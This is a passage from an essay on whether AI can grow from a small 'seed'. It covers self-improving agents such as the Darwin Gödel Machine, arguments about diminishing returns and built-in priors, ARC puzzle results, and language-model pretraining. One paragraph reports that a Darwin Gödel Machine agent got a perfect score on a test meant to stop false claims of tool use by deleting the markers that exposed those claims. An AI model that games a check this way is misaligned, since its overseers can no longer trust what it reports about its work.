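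The pretrained model already contained most of the necessary knowledge, and self-play may largely have taught it to use that knowledge more reliably, so these results do not show a small seed growing into a reasoner. They do suggest that the quality of the verifier affects how long such a system can keep improving. Running code or playing out a game provides new evidence about what is true, whereas a majority vote does not. With enough computation, running code or playing out games can reveal much that was only implicit in the rules.

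### A learning rule found by machine

AlphaZero, Absolute Zero and R-Zero all kept the learning rules that people gave them. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine discover the learning rule.

The researchers trained many agents in many environments, mostly video games. After each stretch of play, a second network, the meta-network, used a record of what had happened to compute how each agent should change its choices and predictions. The meta-network thus served as the learning rule, and the researchers adjusted it so that the agents would earn higher scores. They left the meaning of some predictions unspecified, so the process could invent useful quantities that nobody had thought of.

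The seed was the design of the two networks and the method for adjusting the meta-network. There was no pretrained model, and the game scores served as the verifier. The rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed every existing human-designed rule on those games. After subtracting what random play would earn, its typical score was almost 14 times that of a human tester. It also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it, and a rule discovered in a more varied set of 103 environments was more general still. Finding the first rule took about as much experience per game as three ordinary training runs.

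Finding this rule is direct evidence that machines can improve the way they learn. It is only one level of improvement, because people designed the procedure that found the rule, and the rule did not lead to a better procedure. The experiments do not show where progress would level off if it had.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A program that improves its own code may stop improving very soon. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. Applied to itself, it might become 20% faster. The faster version might gain another 3%, and after a few more rounds there would be nothing left to gain. The program would run faster, but it would have no new techniques for optimizing code.

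The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more ambitious design in 2003, the Gödel machine. Its seed includes a first program for acting in the world, a definition of the machine's goal, and axioms describing its hardware, its environment and its own code. Part of the program searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that

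expected success if it makes the change now > expected success if it keeps searching

Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better change later. A machine that satisfies this condition therefore cannot trap itself with a change that helps now but blocks something better, at least if its axioms are true. The machine uses a proof checker as its verifier and has no pretrained model.

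The Gödel machine has made little progress in practice. It is extremely difficult to prove that a change to a complicated program will help in a messy world, and Yampolskiy groups the design with infeasible brute-force methods. Gödel's theorem also implies that the machine must forgo some beneficial changes because their benefit can't be proved from its axioms. Engineers rarely have such proofs either, so they make a change and test it.

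The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. Its seed is a simple coding agent made of a language model and a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent proposes a change to its own program and writes it, producing a new agent. The verifier is a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Agents that still work go into an archive, and the system picks parents from it, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. It keeps weaker agents too, because one may lead to a good design later.

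After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new agents had better tools for viewing and editing files, and some generated several solutions and chose between them. Results were worse in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, which suggests the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

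But the language model did most of the reasoning, and it never changed. Pretraining had given it a vast amount of knowledge, and its abilities limited what the surrounding program could achieve. By late 2025, newer models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench tasks with quite simple tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a problem familiar from Lenat's work. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed such claims.

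One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine from late 2025, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, since an agent with a high score does not always produce good offspring. Another, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al., 2026), can also rewrite its own procedure for proposing changes. It added features such as a lasting memory and a record of its own performance, which also helped in fields other than the one where they arose. This is closer to full recursive self-improvement, but the language model remained fixed and people still decided how to test the agents.

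### Do good ideas become harder to find?

Each improvement might be harder than the last, even for a system with a good verifier and full control over its code. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses this point to argue against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and harder to fool.

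Thorstad takes his evidence from economics. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so the industry had to keep adding researchers and money to maintain that rate. This also qualifies Hall's best example, science, which may have no ceiling but has needed ever more effort to keep up its pace.

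In a 2022 working paper of the same title, Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the job gets only ten times faster. Building chip factories, building power stations and testing new designs all take time. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

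The effect of diminishing returns depends on how steep they are. Thorstad discusses a formula of Bostrom's, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. Suppose a system does all the research on itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence I, and that difficulty is proportional to I^β. Then

dI/dt = I / I^β = I^(1−β)

If intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 1 per year, the time it takes to grow a thousandfold varies enormously:

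| β | Effect of progress on difficulty | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Further progress gets easier | 1 year |
| 0 | No effect | 7 years |
| ½ | Further progress gets harder | 61 years |
| 1 | Difficulty rises as fast as intelligence | 999 years |

Bostrom's most dramatic scenario matches the first row. Thorstad rightly objects that Bostrom supports it with the history of computer chips while treating the effort behind them as constant. But growth never stops, even in the last row. Diminishing returns can slow self-improvement, but a complete stall requires another cause, such as a flawed verifier or a task with nothing left to learn.

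The formula also leaves out copying. Once a machine can do research, its owners can run thousands of copies, so total effort may grow faster than the intelligence of any one copy. Thorstad answers that diminishing returns come from the problem, whoever works on it. That is true, but people could only keep up with the difficulty of making better chips by hiring more engineers, and copying a program is much quicker than training an engineer. Thorstad himself notes that some models that predict explosive growth already include diminishing returns. The disagreement is therefore mainly about quantities that nobody has measured well for AI research done by AI.

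The evidence that intelligence grows slowly also depends on the units. Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But every 400 points on the Elo scale multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. In 2025 the research group METR offered one, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But people did most of the research behind that growth, and spending on computation also rose very quickly.

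Thorstad's argument is strongest against an explosion that carries machines far beyond human intelligence. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder modest progress beyond what we know now. Turing's child machine would only need to reach an adult's level, so how far a system gets before it stalls matters more to his plan than whether it eventually stalls.

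## How much should designers build in?

A system might get further before it stalls if its designers built more into it at the start. Lenat took this idea to an extreme with Cyc, whose makers typed in millions of facts. Few researchers recommend that now, but researchers still disagree about whether a seed should contain basic concepts, such as the idea that objects continue to exist when nobody sees them, or only general methods of learning. A blank start is impossible because every learner needs some inductive bias.

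### What an assumption gains and costs

Suppose a robot has to learn how long it takes to travel along each of 100 corridors in a hospital. It times itself repeatedly, and each measurement has a random error of about one second. One designer builds in the assumption that time is proportional to length, so the robot has only one number to learn, its speed. Another designer assumes nothing about the corridors, so the robot has to learn 100 separate times. If the robot spreads its measurements evenly, the average squared error of its predictions is

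b² + k/n

Here n is the number of measurements, k is how many numbers the robot has to learn, and b is the typical error that would remain even with unlimited data. If time is proportional to length, b is zero for both designs. But if carpets in some corridors slow the robot down, predictions from even the best single speed might be off by about 0.3 seconds, so b² would be about 0.09.

| Measurements | One speed, assumption right | One speed, assumption wrong | No assumption |
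|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

When the assumption is right, the robot needs a hundredth of the data it would need without it. When the assumption is wrong, the robot still does better for the first 1,100 measurements, but it hardly improves after that. A designer who knew about the carpets could build in two speeds and keep nearly all the benefit. A robot that had already worked in other hospitals might learn on its own that the type of floor matters.

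The same thing happened in image recognition. Convolutional networks are built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared them with a transformer, the design behind most language models. The transformer had to learn almost everything about how the parts of a picture fit together. The convolutional networks did better after training on 1.3 million pictures, but the transformer did slightly better after 300 million.

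### The case for a rich start

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, argued in *The Well-Designed Child* (McCarthy, 1997) that designers should build in a good deal. He thought evolution had very likely prepared children to interpret their sensations in terms of objects that persist when nobody perceives them and usually move continuously. A baby that began as a blank slate, as John Locke supposed, would have to work this out from associations among stimuli, even though a toy behind a sofa produces no stimuli. In a 2007 talk with the same title, McCarthy proposed a robot child with mostly the innate abilities that real children seem to have, although he thought designers could sometimes do better than nature.

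Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, argued in *The Emotion Machine* (2006) that people had already tried "baby machines" and failed. Several programs that began with very little built in had improved for a while and then stopped. Minsky suspected that they never developed good new ways to represent knowledge, which is close to Haase's explanation of why AM stalled. He also thought systems become harder to improve as they get better, because any change is more likely to make them worse. Neural networks weaken his argument because they form new internal representations as they train. AlphaZero, for example, learned to evaluate positions without being told what a strong one looks like.

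The best evidence for innate concepts comes from experiments with infants, many of them by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Babies tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so researchers can find out what they expect before they can speak. In 2007 Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed that people start life with separate systems of "core knowledge" for objects, agents, number and space. One experiment on each gives an idea of the evidence:

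| Topic | What the children saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A rod moving behind a block that hid its middle | Four-month-olds then looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had expected one |
| Agents | A hand that kept reaching for the same one of two toys, which then swapped places | Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it followed the first |
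| Number | Many pictures with the same number of dots, then a new number | Six-month-olds noticed a change from 8 dots to 16, but not from 8 to 12 |
| Space | A toy going into one corner of a rectangular room, before an adult turned them around until they lost their bearings | Toddlers searched the right corner and the opposite one equally, ignoring a coloured wall that could have told them which was which |

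These children all had months to learn before they were tested. Newborns shown the rod spend more time looking at the *long* one afterwards, as if they had seen two pieces. In another study, three-month-olds passed a version of the reaching test only after practising with Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys.

Animals provide cleaner evidence than human babies, because researchers can control everything an animal sees from birth. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a triangle partly hidden behind a bar. The chicks later preferred a complete triangle to one with a piece missing. Evolution can therefore build in some knowledge of objects, but it is still uncertain how much human babies start with.

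In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines need something like a baby's "start-up software", including a basic grasp of physics and of other people's goals. They accepted that this could be learned rather than innate, as long as the machine had it early. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN network practised for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the human tester, and scored less than a tenth as much.

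A program can also learn from less data without built-in concepts. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, a relative of AlphaZero, which played 26 Atari games for two hours each. Its typical score was slightly above the human tester's, but it did badly at Frostbite. EfficientZero had no built-in concept of an object. It learned to predict the results of its moves and used those predictions to plan.

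In a 2018 paper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten things to build in, including ways to represent objects, places, paths and causes, and the distinction between a kind of thing and a particular example of it. Marcus pointed out that DeepMind had written the tree search in its Go programs by hand, so their success is hardly an argument against innate structure.

### The case for a spare start

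Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the opposite case in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in the history of AI, researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back, until simpler methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. In chess, deep search beat programs full of human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton gave Go and computer vision as further examples, and concluded that we should want agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

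Applied to the hospital robot, Sutton's view is that n will keep growing until the weaker assumption works better. That is reasonable to expect where experience is easy to get, as it is for a program that can play millions of games against itself. It is less reasonable for a real robot, which can't learn to avoid patients by colliding with thousands of them. Bennett agrees that hand-made constraints scale badly and that scale alone will eventually work, but adds that this claim depends entirely on the word "eventually".

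Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks designers should build in even less. He argued in 2019 that it is very hard for researchers designing AI by hand to discover all the building blocks of intelligence, of which there may be hundreds, and also very hard to work out how to combine them. He proposed that they instead write an "AI-generating algorithm", a search that finds the learner's architecture, its learning rule and the tasks it learns from.

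The learning rule that Oh and colleagues found by machine is an example of one part of this plan, and POET, a program by Rui Wang, Clune and colleagues, is an example of another, finding the tasks. POET invented obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tried each walker on the others' courses. One walker had learned to cross flat ground dragging a knee. It had to learn to stand up on a course with stumps, and when POET moved it back to the flat course, it walked better than before. POET also produced walkers that could cross some difficult courses on which ordinary training from scratch failed.

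The main objection to Clune's plan is the amount of computation it would need, because each trial in the search may be an entire course of learning. Engineers would have to search with far less computation than evolution used, and one obvious way is to build in some of what they already know.

### Learning from what a child hears and sees

The BabyLM challenge tests how much a language model can learn from a realistic amount of language. Since 2023, teams have trained models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age twelve, or on 10 million in a harder track. Commercial models train on trillions. The organisers want to find more efficient training methods and, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), to make experiments on models more relevant to people.

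*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard training collection that includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles. A model may go through it up to ten times. Entrants most often tried a curriculum, such as starting with easier text, but changes to the network or the training task were more effective. One winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text in which a varying share of the words is hidden. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track changed which words it hid as training went on.

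The kind of training text seems to matter less than one might expect. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared child-directed speech with Wikipedia text in English, French and German, and found that neither of the two types of model tested needed child-directed speech to learn grammar well.

These successful changes all improve how the model learns. That doesn't show built-in grammar would fail, because few teams tried it. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) takes a middle course by training a network on abstractly structured data before showing it any language. The network then starts learning language with useful biases that nobody had to specify.

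One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 89%. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in the 2026 challenge for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in that track was 80.75% in early May.

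A network can therefore learn much of basic grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, without built-in rules. It still often fails on harder constructions, such as questions that refer to something several clauses away. Charpentier and colleagues also found that these models cannot reliably pick up a task from a prompt. Networks seem to need billions of words to gain this ability, though a twelve-year-old can do it easily.

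Children also see what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network to match words with pictures, using 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one boy wore between the ages of six months and two years. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking hours. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, the network picked the right one 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With pictures of unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, it was right only 35% of the time. The network had no built-in concept of objects or of what speakers intend, but people had transcribed the speech, so it did not have to find the words in a stream of sound.

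A network can also learn some core knowledge. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained networks to predict the missing parts of ordinary videos. The networks' prediction errors rose when a video showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing or changing shape. Even a week of training video was enough for a network to detect such events better than chance. This shows that designers may not have to write such knowledge in, though it doesn't show that babies learn about objects in the same way.

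### Puzzles built on core knowledge

Chollet published the ARC puzzles with his 2019 definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only core knowledge of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, so that knowing more facts would be no advantage. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder set. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

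For several years ARC seemed to support the rich start, because people found the puzzles easy and language models did very badly. Systems have now largely solved all three versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the top score in that year's competition, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the early scores on ARC-AGI-3, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results from December 2026:

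| Test | Earlier best score | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 competition | 24% (November 2025) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (March 2026), 7.8% (July 2026) | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves | 99.9% (September 2026) | 100% |

A program with hand-written core knowledge did fairly well with very little computation. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network. It evolves short programs that describe each puzzle compactly, with the help of pattern detectors its designers wrote. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Combining it with the neural system that won in 2025 raised the score to 31.53%, higher than either achieved alone.

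Small networks also made progress without hand-written concepts. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the original puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. But Vakde points out that the original practice puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles require. The puzzle designers therefore still supplied the core knowledge, as examples instead of code.

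Systems built on large pretrained models scored much higher. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents use an open model to write programs that transform the grids, test them and revise the answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, which Frieder credits to many separate design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

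Progress on ARC-AGI-3 then followed Sutton's pattern within about two months. In July, Zeng and colleagues released a harness (the software around a model) that makes the model identify the objects in a game, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. The harness raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that were not public, with software that preserved its reasoning but did not prescribe this method. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model inventing a compact notation for the objects and rules in each game. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Bennett had predicted in 2025 that models relying on scale would always struggle with novelty, and this result counts strongly against that prediction.

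Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, although he questioned how robust the ability is. He has a good case that such models are useful, but Astra built them without designers writing in the concepts for each game. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The comparison with people counts only actions within a game and leaves out Astra's enormous prior training, and that training matters under Chollet's own definition of intelligence.

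### Who should find the starting point?

The two camps differ over what to build in, and also over who should find it:

| Proposal | What the designers build in | How the system gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat | Facts | By reading and learning, once it knows enough |
| McCarthy and Marcus | Concepts such as object and cause | By learning with those concepts |
| Sutton | General methods of search and learning | By applying them to large amounts of experience |
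| Clune | A search for good learners and tasks | From the learners that the search finds |

Sutton and Marcus disagree less about what to build in than they seem to. Marcus lists the assumption behind convolution among the things to build in, and Sutton mentions convolution approvingly as one of the few built-in notions that modern vision networks use. The assumption is a human insight about pictures, though it isn't specific to objects such as cats or chairs. Much of the argument is therefore about how specific an assumption can be before it does more harm than good.

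The evidence from infants and chicks suggests that having certain concepts early helps. It does not show that people should write those concepts into a program, since evolution found them by search and fitted them into a genome with limited room. People may also describe a concept badly. For example, a rule that objects are solid and keep their shape is wrong for water, smoke and blankets.

But if designers leave a concept out of the seed program, the system has to learn it from data or a search has to find it, and either could take far more effort than writing a page of code. Designers have most reason to build in an assumption when it is easy to state, almost certainly true, and hard to learn. For a hospital robot, the assumption that space is three-dimensional meets all three conditions. The assumption that one speed suits every corridor is easy to state but meets neither of the other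 two.

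## Are today's language models grown from a small seed?

Language models are the most successful example so far of a system learning concepts that its programmers didn't write in. The program that trains a language model is short, but the model learns from trillions of words of text, most of it written by people. Whether the seed is small therefore depends on whether the text counts as part of it.

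### A short program and a long text

A language model starts with random parameters and produces gibberish. In pretraining, it reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce

log₂ 1/p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. After "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 1/8 scores 3, and one that gives it 1/2 scores 1. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times, and nothing in it mentions France.

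Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, published a compact example, nanochat, in October 2025. It has about 8,000 lines of code, roughly a third of a megabyte, and covers everything from splitting text into tokens to chatting with the finished model. The first version trained a model with 561 million parameters on about 54 gigabytes of text in four hours, for about $100. Changing a single setting makes the model bigger, so a larger model needs almost no extra code.

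Nanochat depends on PyTorch, a much larger software library, rather as a genome depends on an egg. But most of PyTorch is there for speed and convenience. In 2024 Karpathy wrote a program of about 1,000 lines of C that trains a model of GPT-2's design without PyTorch.

Kimi K2 is a useful example of a larger model because its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published the figures in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually publish such figures for their best models. The text sizes below assume about four bytes per token and six bytes per word.

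| | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Nanochat's code | 0.3 megabytes |
| Human genome | 775 megabytes |
| Language a child hears by age twelve (100 million words) | 600 megabytes |
| Kimi K2's weights (a trillion parameters) | 1 terabyte |
| Kimi K2's training text (15.5 trillion tokens) | 60 terabytes |

Kimi K2 thus received about 100,000 times as much language as a twelve-year-old. But the child also receives visual data. At 10 million bits per second, one eye delivers about 280 terabytes in twelve years of waking life, more than all of Kimi K2's text. Most of that visual data is fine detail that nobody could learn anything from, whereas people wrote the text to tell each other things.

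Kimi K2 can't simply store its training text. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues measured how much GPT-style models can memorise and found it was about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate Kimi K2 could store around 450 gigabytes, less than 1% of the text, so it has to learn regularities as well as facts.

### Is the text part of the seed?

If the seed is what designers supply before learning begins, it does not include the training text. A language model then starts from a tiny seed and learns from an immense amount of text, which is fairly close to Turing's plan for the child machine, except that Turing's machine would learn from a teacher.

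But the weights are the result of running a short program on the text, so almost all the information in them about the world came from the text. This is post-genomic knowledge, such as calculus and cookery, which people worked out over many generations and the model receives in writing. At 2,000 words a day for 250 days a year, a writer would need about 20 million years to produce the roughly 10 trillion words of Kimi K2's training text, compared with 2,000 years of work for Cyc. The figure is rough because some of the text is repetition or the output of other models.

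Language models are therefore strong evidence that a short program can absorb much of what a civilisation knows and do a wide range of intellectual work with it, but weak evidence that a short program could produce such knowledge by itself. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. This stage starts from the whole pretrained model, which is a terabyte, whereas pretraining starts from a third of a megabyte. Projects like Absolute Zero also start from a pretrained model, though a smaller one.

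### Experience against the written record

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". They argue that developers have used up most of the best human data, or soon will, and that human text can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Imitation also passes on people's errors. A system that had learned to reason from the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. To get beyond what people already know, a system has to act in the world and find out where its ideas fail.

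They want agents that live through one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and that get their rewards from the consequences of their actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what experts already believe makes a good cake, whereas someone who eats the cake can report that a strange recipe worked. Similarly, an agent that helps a user get fitter could take its reward from the user's heart rate and sleep.

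This does not rule out starting with human data. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

Sutton later went further. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal in the outside world that could show it to be wrong. When Patel suggested that human text might at least provide good initial beliefs, Sutton answered that without a goal there is no truth for those beliefs to be about. *Experience beats knowledge*, a 2025 NUS News report, describes a video he used to illustrate learning from experience, in which an infant crawls around and examines toys. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at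 roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Karpathy replied in October 2025 that animals are a misleading model for engineers. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution supplied most of the ability, and engineers cannot rerun evolution. They need another way to reach a good starting point, and Karpathy called pretraining a "crappy evolution" that is practical with today's technology.

Learning by trial and error requires a starting point that sometimes leads to success. AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without human games because even when two players move at random, the game ends and one of them wins, so there is something to learn from at once. It later won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A system that tried to write useful programs by typing at random would almost never succeed, so if it learned only from success, it would never get started.

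In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much pretraining helps. It made R1-Zero by taking a pretrained model and training it further on problems with checkable answers, without any worked solutions from people. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. A network that started with random parameters would have had no correct answers to learn from.

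This argument is weaker against Sutton than it looks, because experience offers more than rewards. A robot that tries to predict what its camera will show next gets feedback at every moment, just as a language model does at every token. It could learn a lot about objects and movement before it achieved any goal. But to learn calculus, it would still have to either learn to read or rediscover calculus itself, which took humanity about 300,000 years.

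Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution is weak in one respect. Pretraining supplies facts as well as the ability to learn, while the genome contains no facts about subjects such as geography, so pretraining fills the roles of both genes and culture. Karpathy acknowledges this, and even suspects that all the memorised knowledge holds models back. He would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can think and looks facts up, and has guessed that a billion parameters might eventually be enough. At one byte each, that would be a gigabyte, about the size of the genome. Nobody has built such a core. If someone did, it would be a small seed, but engineers would have found it by first training on the human record.

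### How much of training is now experience?

Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of training computation. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on the final training of R1, roughly 5% of what it had spent on the final training run of the underlying model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, in December 2025, the figure was more than 10%. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, credits long investment in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

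Practice teaches a model less than its share of the computation suggests. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and ends in a pass or fail, the result carries at most one bit, the limit Turing noticed in teaching by reward and punishment. Reading 10,000 tokens of new text supplies tens of thousands of bits that the model did not predict, although much of that is useless detail. Most of a model's knowledge therefore still comes from text, even when half the computation goes to practice, and practice mainly adds skill at using that knowledge.

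Much of this experience also takes place in worlds that people design. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that builds simulated jobs for AI agents to practise in. Such an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but only from those the designers thought to simulate.

### What Silver and Sutton have founded

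Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment ever. It aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh, who led the work in which a machine discovered a better learning rule, was among the six people who joined by September. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply chips for what Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls "superlearners".

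Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with a former student, Khurram Javed, after both left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company. The lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that never stops learning. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the agent is meant to run on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

The company takes its name from a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches a door. The agent is supposed to work in a cycle:

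1. It picks out features of its experience that seem worth controlling.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing about each feature, and learns an option for doing so.
3. It learns to predict where each option leads.
4. It plans with those predictions, and keeps the features that turn out to be useful in planning.

The designers supply the cycle but none of the features or options, so this is a seed in the strict sense. It also avoids the problem Haase found in AM, because each pass through the cycle provides material for the next.

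OaK needs a network that can keep learning throughout its lifetime, but ordinary networks gradually lose that ability. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of picture-sorting tasks in a row. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a network with no hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values so the network always has some fresh ones. Networks also tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones, a related problem that Sutton called "totally curable" in the Sequoia interview.

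Sutton and Javed also think that training on synthetic data is a mistake, because the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent. An agent's picture of the world will always be an approximation that needs constant correction. That is a good reason to keep learning after release, but it does not show that an agent should start without the human record. So far the news from both companies is about plans, money and staff, so neither provides evidence that a general system can grow from experience alone.

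### Thórisson's claims of 2017

In 2017 Thórisson gave several reasons why neural networks could not become general. At the time they were fair descriptions of most networks in use. They have aged unevenly:

| Claim in 2017 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A network can learn only one task | False |
| Earlier learning does not speed up later learning | False for pretrained models |
| A network forgets old tasks when it learns new ones | Still a problem, but manageable |
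| Developers have to switch off learning at release | Still the usual practice |
| Designers choose the tasks and the inputs | Largely true of inputs, not of tasks |

The claim about single tasks no longer holds at all. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, analysing scientific data, building and testing a website, and troubleshooting problems it sees on the screen. Nobody wrote a separate program for each task. AERA's demonstrations, by comparison, covered two kinds of interview. GPT-6 Astra also sets its own subgoals, which Thórisson thought systems built in the usual way could not do.

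A pretrained model can learn a new task in seconds from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. When developers do change the weights, the model may forget some of what it learned earlier, but they can reduce this by mixing some of the old material into the new training.

The claim about switching learning off has held up best. Most models' weights do not change after release. A model can still learn within a conversation and save notes in files, so if it works out the rules of a game, it can use them the next day by rereading its notes. But it will not get faster at the game through practice. Learning after release is technically possible. In September 2025 the software company Cursor described how it trained its code-completion model on whether users accepted its suggestions, and released an improved version several times a day. Thórisson attributed the rarity of such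 learning to networks changing unpredictably outside the laboratory, and developers still have this reason to test one fixed version before they release it.

### The work that people do first

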